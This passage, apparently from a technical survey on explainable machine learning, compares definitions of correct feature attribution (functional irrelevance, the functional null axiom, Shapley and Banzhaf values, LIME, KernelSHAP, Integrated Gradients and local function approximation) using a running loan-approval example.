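- pointwise irrelevant at x if the slope ∂f/∂xⱼ is zero there.

Global irrelevance implies local irrelevance, because a g that works for every input also works in any small region. Local irrelevance implies pointwise irrelevance, because the output stays constant as xⱼ moves slightly, so the output's slope with respect to xⱼ is zero.

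Neither implication holds in reverse, as the function f(x₁) = max(0, x₁)² shows. It equals 0 when x₁ is negative and x₁² otherwise. At x₁ = −1, small changes to x₁ leave the output at 0, so x₁ is locally irrelevant. It is not globally irrelevant, because f(1) = 1. At x₁ = 0, the slope is zero, so x₁ is pointwise irrelevant. It is not locally irrelevant, because every region around 0 contains positive values, where the output rises.

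Saliency scores a feature by the slope of the model's output with respect to that feature, so a score of zero establishes only pointwise irrelevance. Raskutti and colleagues list saliency under local irrelevance, but the condition they give is the pointwise one. They computed saliency maps for ten images of the digit 0, half of which the network had classified with very high confidence. The maps for the confident predictions were close to zero because the network's output had levelled off. If these maps were evidence of global irrelevance, hardly any pixel would matter. But the slopes used by Integrated Gradients, taken between the blank reference image and the digit, were still large.

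In the loan example, the model depends globally on all three features, but for the approved applicant, income is the only feature that changes the output when changed alone.

The local and pointwise definitions assume that features can vary continuously, so they do not apply directly to yes-or-no features. The rule can be extended to intermediate values, but different extensions can give different answers. Under the earlier formula I × (S + G − SG), savings are pointwise irrelevant at the applicant's input but not locally irrelevant, because they begin to matter as soon as G falls slightly below 1. Under I × min(1, S + G), which gives the same eight decisions, savings are also locally irrelevant. For a yes-or-no rule, it is safer to check directly what happens when one feature changes alone.

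### Why the rule has to be global

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that two requirements on attribution scores conflict. The first is that any feature that is irrelevant near the input must score zero. The second is completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the difference between the prediction and the output for a reference input. Their proof uses a model that returns 1 if x₁ is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. Suppose x₁ is −5 in the reference and 5 in the actual input. No small change to any feature affects the output, so every feature would have to score zero, but completeness requires the scores to add up to 1.

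The same problem arises with yes-or-no features. If the lender dropped the income requirement and approved anyone with savings or a guarantor, removing either one alone would not change the decision for an applicant with both. Both features would score zero, even though together they account for the whole difference from an applicant with neither. Scores that must add up to that difference can therefore be required to be zero only for globally irrelevant features. Saliency can give locally irrelevant features a score of zero because its scores don't have to add up to a particular total.

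### The functional null axiom

Shapley values satisfy the null axiom, which resembles the basic requirement but applies to the value function v rather than to the model f. In game theory, a null player never changes the value of a group by joining it, and the axiom gives such a player a score of zero. For an attribution, feature i scores zero if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every set S. Since v can depend on a feature that f does not depend on, the axiom does not guarantee that such a feature scores zero.

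*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) therefore states a separate axiom about f. It applies to methods that remove sets of features, record how the model's behaviour changes and combine the results into scores. Such a method satisfies the functional null axiom if, whenever f ignores a feature, every score for that feature or for a set containing it is zero at every input.

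They show the difference with the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which never uses x₂. In their example, X₁ and X₂ are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation σ. The input is x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, and v follows the conditional formula. Since a case with X₂ = 1 has an expected X₁ of σ, the four values are

$$v(\varnothing)=0,\qquad v(\{1\})=0,\qquad v(\{2\})=\sigma,\qquad v(\{1,2\})=f(0,1)=0.$$

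The Shapley values are therefore

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[(0-0)+(0-\sigma)\bigr]=-\tfrac{\sigma}{2},\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\bigl[(\sigma-0)+(0-0)\bigr]=\tfrac{\sigma}{2}.$$

With a correlation of 0.8, the unused feature x₂ scores 0.4, and x₁, the only feature in the formula, scores −0.4. (The paper gives −σ/2 as the score for x₂, but this is the score for x₁. The argument only requires the score for x₂ to differ from zero.) The game-theoretic null axiom still holds because learning the value of x₂ changes the expected output from 0 to σ, so x₂ is not a null player.

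The marginal formula avoids this because it draws the stand-ins the same way regardless of the kept features, so keeping or replacing a feature the model ignores cannot affect v. Every contribution of that feature is zero, and so is its Shapley value. The same holds when a single reference input supplies the stand-ins.

The conditional formula can also err in the opposite direction. When income and savings always went together in the records, it gave the guarantor a score of zero, although a guarantor can change the model's decision.

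Gevaert and Saeys offer their axiom as a description of a method's behaviour, not as a requirement for every good method. They note that some users may want to credit an unused feature that is strongly correlated with a used one. For example, a lender's model might ignore race but use postcodes. A score of zero for race would be correct about the function but would not show that the model treats racial groups alike.

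Judging an attribution by the model's function also makes its correctness depend on inputs that may never occur. Raskutti and colleagues consider data in which x₁ and x₂ are always equal. The functions x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 then give the same output on every real case. Only the second depends on x₁, since changing the input from (0, 0) to (2, 0), a case that never occurs in the data, raises its output from 0 to 1.

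In another simulation, the response depended on the average of two nearly identical features. Integrated Gradients gave high scores to both. A method that retrains the model without one feature gave little importance to either, because the remaining feature supplied almost the same information. The high scores are correct if the question is what the function uses.

### What a zero score leaves open

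The functional null axiom requires a feature the model ignores to get an attribution of zero, but it allows a feature the model uses to get zero too. Raskutti and colleagues stress this distinction because many methods add up positive and negative effects, which can cancel out.

A lamp is on when exactly one of its two switches is on. Both switches are on, so the lamp is off, and in the reference input both switches are off. Starting from the reference, turning on the first switch before the second changes the output from 0 to 1, while turning it on after the second changes the output from 1 to 0. These changes average to zero, so the first switch scores zero, and by symmetry so does the second. Yet turning off either switch alone would turn the lamp on.

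Integrated Gradients can fail to reveal dependence for a similar reason. For f(x) = x − x², with 0 as the reference and 1 as the input, the slope is positive over the first half of the path and negative over the second, so the two halves cancel and the attribution is zero. Averaging over many cases can also hide dependence. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and x₂ averages zero, the average output of x₁x₂ is zero whatever the value of x₁.

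A feature may also score zero only because it has the same value in the input and the reference. Income scored zero for this reason when the reference was an applicant with adequate income but no savings or guarantor. Gevaert and Saeys call a feature locally independent if removing it never affects the explained behaviour at that input, whatever else the method has removed. Local independence depends on how the method removes features, so changing the reference can make the feature relevant.

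If a method satisfies the functional null axiom, an exact non-zero score for postcode proves that the function depends on postcode, but a zero score does not prove that the function ignores it. An estimated score may be non-zero only because of estimation error.

### Main effects and interactions

The function also contains information about how features combine. Gevaert and Saeys describe this with an additive functional decomposition, which writes f as a sum of parts, each depending only on its own set of features:

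$$f(x)=\sum_{S\subseteq N} g_S(x_S).$$

The part for the empty set is a constant. Parts for single features are main effects, and parts for larger sets are interactions. In x₁ + x₂x₃, for example, x₁ has a main effect and x₂ interacts with x₃.

A function can be split into a sum of parts in more than one way. For example, x₁ + x₂x₃ is also the sum of 2x₁ and x₂x₃ − x₁, where the second part involves all three features. That three-feature part is avoidable, but x₂ and x₃ must appear together in some part, because no sum of separate functions of x₂ and x₃ equals their product. Gevaert and Saeys prove that every function has a unique minimal dependency structure, the smallest collection of feature sets needed to write it as a sum of parts that each depend on one set. For x₁ + x₂x₃, the sets are {x₁} and {x₂, x₃}. A function does not depend on a feature if and only if the feature appears in none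 of the sets in its minimal dependency structure.

The function therefore determines which features it uses and which interactions are unavoidable. To give the parts definite sizes, we have to say what it means to remove a feature. Once v is fixed, we can calculate the part for a set by taking its value and subtracting all the parts for smaller sets within it:

$$g_S(x_S)=v(S)-\sum_{T\subsetneq S}g_T(x_T).$$

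Gevaert and Saeys prove that every additive decomposition has this form for some way of removing features, so choosing a decomposition is equivalent to choosing how to remove features. The table shows the parts for the approved applicant under two of the earlier references.

| Part | Reference: applicant with none of the three | Reference: each feature 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | 0 | 3/8 |
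| Income | 0 | 3/8 |
| Savings | 0 | 1/8 |
| Guarantor | 0 | 1/8 |
| Income and savings | 1 | 1/8 |
| Income and guarantor | 1 | 1/8 |
| Savings and guarantor | 0 | −1/8 |
| All three | −1 | −1/8 |

Each column adds up to 1, the model's output. In the first column, no feature has an effect by itself, because adding only one to an empty application never secures the loan. Adding income and savings together secures it, and so does adding income and a guarantor. The applicant has both combinations, so the −1 brings the total down from 2 to 1.

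### Dividing an interaction

A feature attribution gives each feature one score, so an effect that belongs to a pair of features must be divided between them by some rule. Shapley values divide each effect equally among the features involved. In the first column, income receives half of each pair's 1 and a third of the −1, which gives 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3. Savings receive 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

The proof that Shapley values are unique, which Gevaert and Saeys reproduce, shows why the shares are equal. In a game where a group earns 1 if it contains both income and savings, and 0 otherwise, the guarantor is a null player and scores zero. Efficiency, the game-theoretic form of completeness, requires the other two scores to sum to 1. Anonymity requires that swapping players' labels only swaps their scores, so income and savings each get 1/2. Linearity then extends the result to all games, because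 every game is a weighted sum of games of this kind.

Equal shares are a reasonable default when both features are needed and neither has any effect alone. But the function does not require equal shares, or even scores that add up to the total effect. The Banzhaf value, another score from game theory, averages a feature's contribution over all sets of the other features with equal weight. Against an applicant with none of the three, it gives income 3/4 and savings and the guarantor 1/4 each, for a total of 5/4. Adding the features in a fixed order of income, savings and guarantor gives 0, 1 and 0, which add up to 1. Both methods give zero to a feature that never affects the function's output.

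Another solution is to score interacting features as a group instead of dividing the effect between them, as Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) do in *How does this interaction affect me?*. For x₁x₂ + x₃, with a reference at which both terms are zero, their method gives the pair x₁ and x₂ a score of x₁x₂, and gives x₃ its own value.

Even a group score requires a convention. Suppose that "bad" and "awful" each lower a review's sentiment score by 3 and together lower it by 5. The group's score could be the joint effect, −5, or only the interaction part, which is +1 because the separate effects add up to −6. Tsang and colleagues report the joint effect and argue that a positive score for two negative words would confuse readers.

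Their method also merges overlapping interactions so that no feature belongs to two groups. In the loan example, each pair of features interacts for some value of the third, so the method would merge all three into one group with a score of 1 relative to an applicant with none of them. This score is accurate, but it does not show the separate roles of income, savings and the guarantor.

### Building scores from simple functions

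Taimeskhanov and Garreau argue that the usual axioms are too restrictive, and propose to avoid most of them by starting from functions so simple that their scores seem obvious. If the model is smooth, then completeness, linearity and a score of zero for ignored features make each feature's score equal to the model's slope in that feature times the feature's distance from the reference, plus a remainder. If the scores also change only in proportion to changes in the model, the remainder has a bound that grows with the number of features and the curvature of the function. The remainder is zero for a linear model, so the axioms determine its scores completely. The bound may be too loose to show that methods agree when a model is strongly curved and has thousands of inputs.

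Their alternative keeps linearity and adds a continuity condition, under which models with nearly equal outputs everywhere get nearly equal scores. With two features between 0 and 1, it works as follows:

1. Take an indicator function, which returns 1 inside a rectangle and 0 outside. Let the rectangle contain values of x₁ from a to b and values of x₂ from c to d.
2. Give the first feature a score of d − c if x₁ lies between a and b, and zero otherwise. Give the second a score of b − a if x₂ lies between c and d, and zero otherwise.
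3. Approximate the model by dividing the input space into small rectangles with a constant output in each.
4. Add up the scores for the rectangles, weighted by these outputs, and let the rectangles shrink.

The reason for the lengths in step 2 is that a condition which nearly every input meets explains little. If the rectangle covers almost the full range of x₂, being inside it depends mainly on x₁, so x₁ gets the larger score. The final scores are

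$$\phi_1(x)=\int_0^1 f(x_1,y)\,dy,\qquad \phi_2(x)=\int_0^1 f(y,x_2)\,dy.$$

Each feature's score is its partial dependence, the model's average output when that feature keeps its value and the other feature varies uniformly.

These scores fail the functional null axiom. The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ never uses x₂, yet x₂ scores 1/2, the model's average output, at every input. The starting scores already fail the axiom. A rectangle that covers half the range of x₁ and the full range of x₂ defines a function that ignores x₂, but step 2 gives x₂ a score of 1/2. For the loan rule, with every combination equally likely, the same averaging gives income 3/4, savings and the guarantor 1/2 each, and favourite colour 3/8.

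Subtracting the model's average output from every score would fix this. Colour would then score zero, and the other three features would score 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8, their main effects in the second column of the table. The framework allows such starting scores, but the reason for choosing them is the axiom itself, that an ignored feature should score zero.

A theorem in the same paper shows that, for continuous models on a bounded input space, every linear and continuous attribution is a weighted average or sum of the model's outputs. The weights may be negative and may depend on the feature and the input. The starting scores for rectangles fix these weights, so choosing the scores is the same as choosing the attribution method. Different choices recover partial dependence and conditional averages, among others. This approach lets people inspect the choice on a simple function, as the example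 with the full range of x₂ shows. But the choice is no less arbitrary than an axiom, and in this case checking an axiom revealed a mistake that intuition had missed.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau also consider choosing the weights by a measure of quality. For a linear model, they use recall, the share of features with large coefficients that the method also gives large scores. The best weights generally depend on the model. Recall does not penalise large scores for unused features, so a method that scored every feature highly would have perfect recall.

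### Why dependence does not fix the size of a score

Raskutti and colleagues measure how far a feature is from being globally irrelevant by the largest change in output it can cause when it changes alone. This number is zero exactly when the function ignores the feature, but using it as the correct score can hide differences between the features the function does use. In the loan example, it is 1 for income, savings and the guarantor, because each can decide the outcome for some applicant. This separates them from favourite colour, but does not reflect that every approval requires income, while savings and a guarantor can replace each other. For a linear model with unbounded inputs, the number is infinite for every feature with a non-zero coefficient.

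Slopes have a different problem, since they depend on the input's units. If a model's output rises by 0.00002 for each extra dollar of income, it rises by 0.02 for each extra thousand dollars. Recording income in thousands of dollars therefore multiplies its slope by 1,000 without changing any prediction.

Many incompatible lists of scores can pass the test of functional dependence. The approved applicant's Shapley and Banzhaf values differ, but both lists give colour a score of zero, as the test requires, and doubling every score in either list would not change that. Choosing among the lists that pass requires another standard, such as how closely a simple formula built from the scores reproduces the model's outputs.

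## Explanations as minimisers of an approximation loss

The last of the four definitions treats a list of scores as a formula that approximates the model. For example, if adequate income is worth 3/4 of a point and savings and a guarantor are worth 1/4 each, we can add up an applicant's points, subtract a constant, and compare the result with the model's decision. The correct scores are those of the formula in a chosen family, usually weighted sums, that comes closest to the model over a chosen set of inputs. The approximation loss is the remaining distance between the formula and the model.

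### LIME and KernelSHAP as regressions

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced this idea with LIME. They define the explanation of an input x as the surrogate g that minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here z is an altered input, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which parts of the original input remain in z. The weight π shrinks as the distance D between z and the original grows, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ. Ω penalises complicated surrogates, and for texts it is infinite for any surrogate with more than K words. Finding the best K words exactly would take too long, so LIME picks them with the lasso, a regression technique that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares.

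The surrogate's inputs record only which parts are present, so it cannot capture some of the model's behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so no list of important patches can explain the label.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values solve a regression of the same form. The surrogate has to match v(S), there is no penalty Ω, and each set S of kept features, out of d in all, has the weight

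$$\pi(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

This weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the formula to equal the base value when S is empty and the prediction when S contains every feature. The resulting method, KernelSHAP, estimates all the scores from one sample of sets. To reach the same accuracy, it needs fewer runs of the model than estimating each Shapley value separately.

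KernelSHAP's weights do not fall with distance from the original input. With 15 features, a set that keeps only one feature produces an input about as far from the original as possible, yet it has the same weight as a set that keeps 14, and 1,716 times the weight of a set that keeps seven or eight. Lundberg and Lee chose the weights because they yield Shapley values. They criticise LIME's weights as heuristic, since LIME's surrogate need not reproduce the prediction it is supposed to explain.

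### Three best formulas for one loan rule

In the loan example, the surrogate is a constant plus a weight for each of income, savings and a guarantor. Minimising three reasonable losses gives three different attributions.

Suppose first that we minimise the squared error over all eight inputs, equally weighted. Every combination occurs once, so the features are uncorrelated, and each coefficient is the approval rate with the feature minus the rate without it. That gives 3/4 − 0 = 3/4 for income and 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 each for savings and the guarantor. The constant is −1/4. These coefficients are also the Banzhaf values when the baseline is an applicant with none of the three.

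If we use only the applicant's input and the three inputs that differ from it in one feature, the answer changes. Removing income leads to a refusal, but removing savings or the guarantor alone leaves the output unchanged. The formula "output = income" therefore fits all four inputs exactly, with coefficients of 1, 0 and 0.

For the Shapley kernel, take the reference distribution in which each feature is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. The base value is 3/8 and the prediction is 1, so the three coefficients must add up to 5/8. With three features, the kernel gives equal weight to the six sets between the empty set and the full one. Savings and the guarantor play the same part, so let c be the coefficient of each, which leaves 5/8 − 2c for income. The squared errors over the six sets add up to

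$$\left(2c-\tfrac14\right)^2+2\left(\tfrac18-c\right)^2+2c^2+\left(\tfrac18-2c\right)^2.$$

The terms are for income alone, savings or the guarantor alone, income with either of them, and savings with the guarantor. The derivative is 24c − 2, so the loss is smallest at c = 1/12, which gives income 11/24. These are the Shapley values from the first table.

| What the formula has to match | Income | Savings | Guarantor | Constant |
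|---|---|---|---|---|
| The decision on all eight inputs, equally weighted | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| The decision on the applicant and her three one-feature changes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| v(S), with the Shapley kernel and both end values exact | 11/24 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 3/8 |

Each row minimises its own loss but no other row's. Over all eight inputs, the formula with coefficients 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 has a mean squared error of 1/16, and the one with 1, 0, 0 has 1/8. On the applicant and her three one-feature changes, the errors are 3/64 and 0 respectively.

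### How much the bandwidth matters

Varying LIME's bandwidth moves the coefficients between those in the first two rows. They are close to 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4 if changing a feature barely lowers an input's weight, and close to 1, 0 and 0 if it removes nearly all of the weight. If each changed feature halves the weight, the coefficients are 8/9, 2/9 and 2/9, and the formula gives the applicant an output of 28/27, slightly above the 1 that represents certain approval.

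Changing the bandwidth can reverse the sign of a score. For the model 2x₁ − 3x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), with removed features set to zero, the coefficient of x₁ is +1/2 when all four combinations of present and removed features have equal weight. It is 0 if each removed feature halves a combination's weight, and it approaches −1 as the neighbourhood becomes very narrow. The sign changes because x₁ raises the output by 2 when x₂ is absent and lowers it by 1 when x₂ is present, and the bandwidth determines how much each case counts.

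This also happens with real software. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) reports that changing the bandwidth can flip the sign of a coefficient, and finds the default value unsatisfactory in many respects. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) reports that an unlucky choice of bandwidth can set the coefficient of an important feature to zero.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, worked out exactly which coefficients LIME's default version for tabular data produces when it draws many samples. For a linear model, the scores are proportional to the model's coefficients, and a feature that the model ignores scores zero apart from sampling noise. But the default version divides each feature's range into four bins and records only whether an altered value stays in its original bin. Two applicants who fall into the same bins therefore get the same explanation,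 and a tiny change that crosses a bin boundary can produce a completely different one. Garreau and von Luxburg also found misleading artefacts when LIME explained decision trees, which divide the inputs along their own boundaries.

### One objective for eight methods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, argue that eight popular methods all do what LIME does, although several of them have quite different origins. They call the common task local function approximation and write it as

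$$g^*=\underset{g\in\mathcal G}{\arg\min}\ \mathbb E_{\xi\sim\mathcal Z}\bigl[\ell(f,g,x,\xi)\bigr].$$

Using it requires four choices:

- the surrogate class 𝒢, which for all eight methods consists of weighted sums
- the neighbourhood 𝒵, a distribution of random noise ξ
- the operation that combines the noise with the input x to give an altered input x_ξ, either addition or multiplication
- the loss ℓ, which measures how far g is from f at x_ξ.

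A loss is valid if its expected value is zero exactly when f(x_ξ) = g(x_ξ) for every ξ in the neighbourhood. For example, a loss that compares only the sizes of slopes is invalid, because it is zero for the model −x and the surrogate x, which disagree everywhere except at 0.

The eight methods need only two losses: squared error, which compares outputs, and gradient matching, which compares slopes. Gradient matching does not determine the surrogate's constant term, because adding a constant to a function does not change its slopes.

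| Method | Altered inputs | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME, a LIME variant for continuous features | x plus Gaussian noise | Squared error |
| SmoothGrad, which averages slopes over noisy copies of x | x plus Gaussian noise | Gradient matching |
| Saliency | x plus Gaussian noise that shrinks to nothing | Gradient matching |
| Integrated Gradients | x times a random number between 0 and 1 | Gradient matching |
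| Gradient × Input | x times a random number just below 1 | Gradient matching |
| LIME | x with random features set to 0, weighted by closeness | Squared error |
| KernelSHAP | x with random features set to 0, weighted by the Shapley kernel | Squared error |
| Occlusion, which removes one feature at a time | x with a single feature set to 0 | Squared error against the fall in output |

For the approved applicant, Occlusion gives scores of 1, 0 and 0, the same as the fit to one-feature changes. KernelSHAP in this table sets removed features to 0, so it compares the applicant with one who has none of the three features, and it gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. To get 11/24, 1/12 and 1/12, the surrogate has to be fitted to the averages v(S), but in the framework it is fitted to f itself.

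Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, had already found part of this pattern. They change the input x to x − I, multiply each feature's score by its change, and add up the products. Infidelity is the expected squared difference between this sum and the actual fall in output, f(x) − f(x − I). Minimising it gives saliency, Occlusion or Shapley values, depending on the distribution of changes, with the scores multiplied by the input in the last two cases. Han and colleagues add the choice of surrogate class and the condition for a valid loss. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that the same idea works for training data. The surrogate then has one coefficient for each training example and predicts the output of a model trained on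 a given subset.

Layer-wise relevance propagation and the related method DeepLIFT can give different scores to the same features in two networks that compute the same function. This definition depends only on the function, so neither method is correct under it.

Attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Using this framework, Han and colleagues attribute such disagreement to differences in the methods' neighbourhoods and loss functions.

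### Integrated Gradients as a minimiser

An average of slopes does not obviously minimise anything, so we derive this case in full. We take zero as the reference and a random number t between 0 and 1. The altered input tx lies on the straight line from the reference to x. We can write it as (ξ₁x₁, …, ξ_dx_d), where every ξᵢ equals t.

The surrogate is g(ξ) = w₁ξ₁ + … + w_dξ_d, and its slope in ξᵢ is simply wᵢ. By the chain rule, the model's slope in ξᵢ is xᵢ times ∂f/∂xᵢ at the point tx. Gradient matching adds up the squared differences between these slopes and averages them over t:

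$$L(w)=\mathbb E_t\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(tx)-w_i\right)^2.$$

The derivative of L with respect to wᵢ is −2 times the average of the expression in brackets. It is zero when wᵢ equals the average of the model's slope:

$$w_i=x_i\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(tx)\,dt.$$

This is the formula for Integrated Gradients. The second derivative is 2, so this solution is a minimum. More generally, squared losses are always smallest at the mean. If t is always close to 1, the average slope becomes the slope at x, which gives Gradient × Input.

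The explanation that minimises the loss can still fit poorly. For 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1, the slope falls from 5 at the start of the line to about 0.034 at the end. The constant that best fits the slope is its average, 0.993, but the root-mean-square error is 1.23.

There is also a small gap in the claim that gradient matching is a valid loss. The functions x₁ and x₂ have the same output everywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so by the framework's definition the loss between them should be zero. But their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the loss is 2. In their proof, Han and colleagues differentiate both sides of f = g, which is valid only if the two functions agree in a whole region and not just on a line. The nonzero loss is an advantage for attribution, since a loss that compared outputs along the line could not distinguish a model that uses x₁ from one that uses x₂.

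### No free lunch

Han and colleagues use the framework to prove that no explanation is best everywhere. They define the distance between a model and a surrogate class as the largest loss of the surrogate whose largest loss is smallest:

$$d(f,\mathcal G)=\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\ \max_{z}\ \ell(f,g,z).$$

When the surrogates are weighted sums, the one that achieves this for the loan rule is −1/3 + 2/3 × income + 1/3 × savings + 1/3 × guarantor. It is never off by more than 1/3, so the distance under squared error is 1/9. Every other weighted sum is off by more than 1/3 for some applicant.

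The theorem states that however small the largest loss of an explanation g* is in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its largest loss is at least d(f, 𝒢). The proof is short:

1. Find the input z* at which g* has its largest loss anywhere.
2. Let the new neighbourhood be the straight line from x to z*.
3. The largest loss on this line is the loss at z*. It cannot be below d(f, 𝒢), because no surrogate in the class has a smaller largest loss than that.

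In the loan example, "output = income" matches the model exactly for the applicant and for any change to one of her features. It fails for someone with adequate income but no savings or guarantor, because the model refuses that person, and any neighbourhood that includes them reveals the error. Han and colleagues state that the theorem also covers discrete inputs. Their straight line does not exist for such inputs, since an applicant either has a guarantor or does not, but a neighbourhood consisting of x and z* can replace it.

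The theorem establishes less than its name suggests, because its bound is the same for every surrogate in the class, however well the surrogate fits the first neighbourhood. It therefore does not show that a good fit in one place makes the fit worse in another. The second neighbourhood can also extend to any input, including ones nobody cares about. The two loan formulas are better evidence of a real conflict, because each fits better than the other on the inputs we chose it for.

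### The rule for choosing a method

When the model belongs to the surrogate class, d(f, 𝒢) is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere. Han and colleagues base their rule for selecting methods on this case. A method passes if, for every model in the surrogate class, some setting of the method's noise makes it return the model itself. They call this model recovery and describe it as a sanity check.

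For the model 2x₁ + 3x₂ at the input (4, 1), Saliency, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the weights 2 and 3, so they pass. Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input, LIME, KernelSHAP and Occlusion fail because they return 8 and 3, the weights multiplied by the input.

For the two gradient methods in the second group, omitting the multiplication solves the problem. Methods that only keep a feature or set it to zero have a deeper problem. If the model is sin(πx) and the input is x = 1, the output is 0 with or without the feature, so these methods cannot distinguish the model from a constant. Han and colleagues therefore recommend methods that add continuous noise, or the modified gradient methods, for continuous features. For binary features, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP and Occlusion. For discrete features with more than two values, they find that no existing method is suitable and suggest designing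 one.

The rule is a good way to catch methods that do not do what their users think, but it assumes that the question is how fast the output changes. The scores 8 and 3 correctly divide the output of 11 between the two features when the reference is zero, and they are more useful than 2 and 3 to a person who asks how the model arrived at 11.

It also leaves the loan example undecided, because LIME, KernelSHAP and Occlusion all pass for yes-or-no features yet give the applicant different scores. They pass only if she has all three features. These methods multiply the input by zeros and ones, which can remove savings from an applicant who has them but cannot add savings for one who doesn't. For someone without savings, they would give savings a score of zero even if the model were a weighted sum with a positive weight on savings. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the choice among the methods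 that pass depends on which neighbourhood suits the context.

### What the experiments tested

Han and colleagues ran three experiments with two data sets. One has 2,938 World Health Organization records on life expectancy, with 20 features, and the other has 9,871 home-equity credit applications, with 24 features. For each data set, they trained a linear or logistic model and three neural networks, and explained predictions for 100 test cases at a time.

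The first experiment compared explanations from the standard software for seven of the methods with explanations computed by directly minimising the corresponding loss. The two versions of each method closely agreed. This confirms the derivations and the code, though a proof had already shown that the methods minimise these losses.

The second experiment used a linear model of life expectancy, so that the true weights were known. Saliency and SmoothGrad recovered these weights, while the other five methods recovered the weights multiplied by the input, as also follows from the algebra.

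The third experiment compared the methods by altering the features each method ranked lowest and measuring how much the prediction changed. A good method should produce a small change, because its lowest-ranked features should not matter. LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best when these features were set to zero, while saliency and SmoothGrad did best when Gaussian noise was added instead. Altering the top-ranked features, where a good method should produce a large change, gave consistent results.

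The no-free-lunch theorem isn't needed to explain this, although Han and colleagues present it as an illustration of the theorem. For the model 2x₁ + 3x₂ at (4, 1), setting x₁ to zero changes the output by 8 and setting x₂ to zero changes it by 3, while moving them by one unit changes it by 2 and 3 respectively. So x₁ is more important in the first test and x₂ in the second, even though the model is linear and the theorem doesn't apply to it. The same pattern appeared for Han and colleagues' linear models, and their neural networks may not have been very different from these. On life expectancy, the networks' test errors were only about 16% lower than the linear model's, and on the credit data their accuracy was 75%, compared with 74% for logistic regression.

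A test that sets features to zero still favours methods that do the same, so the choice of test partly determines which method scores best.

### A small loss can be easy to get

This definition makes the target explicit and the error measurable. Anyone who states the surrogate class, the neighbourhood and the loss can report how well the best surrogate fits. For example, *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) specifies a linear surrogate, 200 samples with Gaussian noise for each explanation, and a kernel width of 0.1. With that width, LIME's original formula would give a sample at a distance of 0.3 about 0.01% of the full weight, so how many of the 200 samples noticeably affect the fit depends heavily on the size of the noise.

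Reporting the loss can prevent a serious misreading. For the lamp that is on when exactly one of its two switches is on, the best weighted sum over all four settings is the constant 1/2, with a coefficient of zero for each switch. These coefficients minimise the loss, but the mean squared error is still 1/4, the same as for a formula that ignores the switches. A reader who sees only the coefficients may conclude that the switches do nothing, but reporting the error as well makes it clear that the formula has failed.

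We can't choose the neighbourhood by minimising the loss, because we would always end up with a tiny one. A weighted sum of d features plus a constant has d + 1 adjustable numbers, so it can always fit the original input and its d one-feature changes perfectly, whatever the model does elsewhere. Any smooth model is nearly linear close to the input, so saliency's loss shrinks to zero with the neighbourhood. Too few samples can also make the loss look small, so Han and colleagues recommend testing each surrogate on altered inputs not used to fit it. They believe LIME's software does not do this.

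The choice of surrogate class also needs a justification. If the surrogate may multiply features together, the earlier formula I × (S + G − SG) reproduces the loan rule exactly, so its loss is zero, but it doesn't give each feature a single score. People choose weighted sums to get such scores, and they accept the resulting error.

### Finding a reason for the neighbourhood

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, look for the missing reasons in the setting where people use the explanation. They argue that faithfulness requires judging an explanation against the model's behaviour, but doesn't determine what the explanation claims, which comparisons are relevant to that claim, or how to combine the results. The explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose can help settle these questions.

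One example is the notice that US lenders must send to people they refuse, stating the "principal reasons" for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by Shapley values against an approved reference applicant, and illustrated this with a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each feature. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the line between approval and refusal. The notice's purpose gives a reason to prefer their set of altered inputs, because the notice is supposed to tell people where they fell short. The official guidance also offers a comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score.

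For the Shapley kernel, they find reasons for and against. Dividing a joint effect between factors avoids counting it in full more than once, which supports the ranking. But the notice should also help people spot errors and improve their applications, and Shapley values can make this harder. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, 2 to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor the notice names. If the figure for credit use were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

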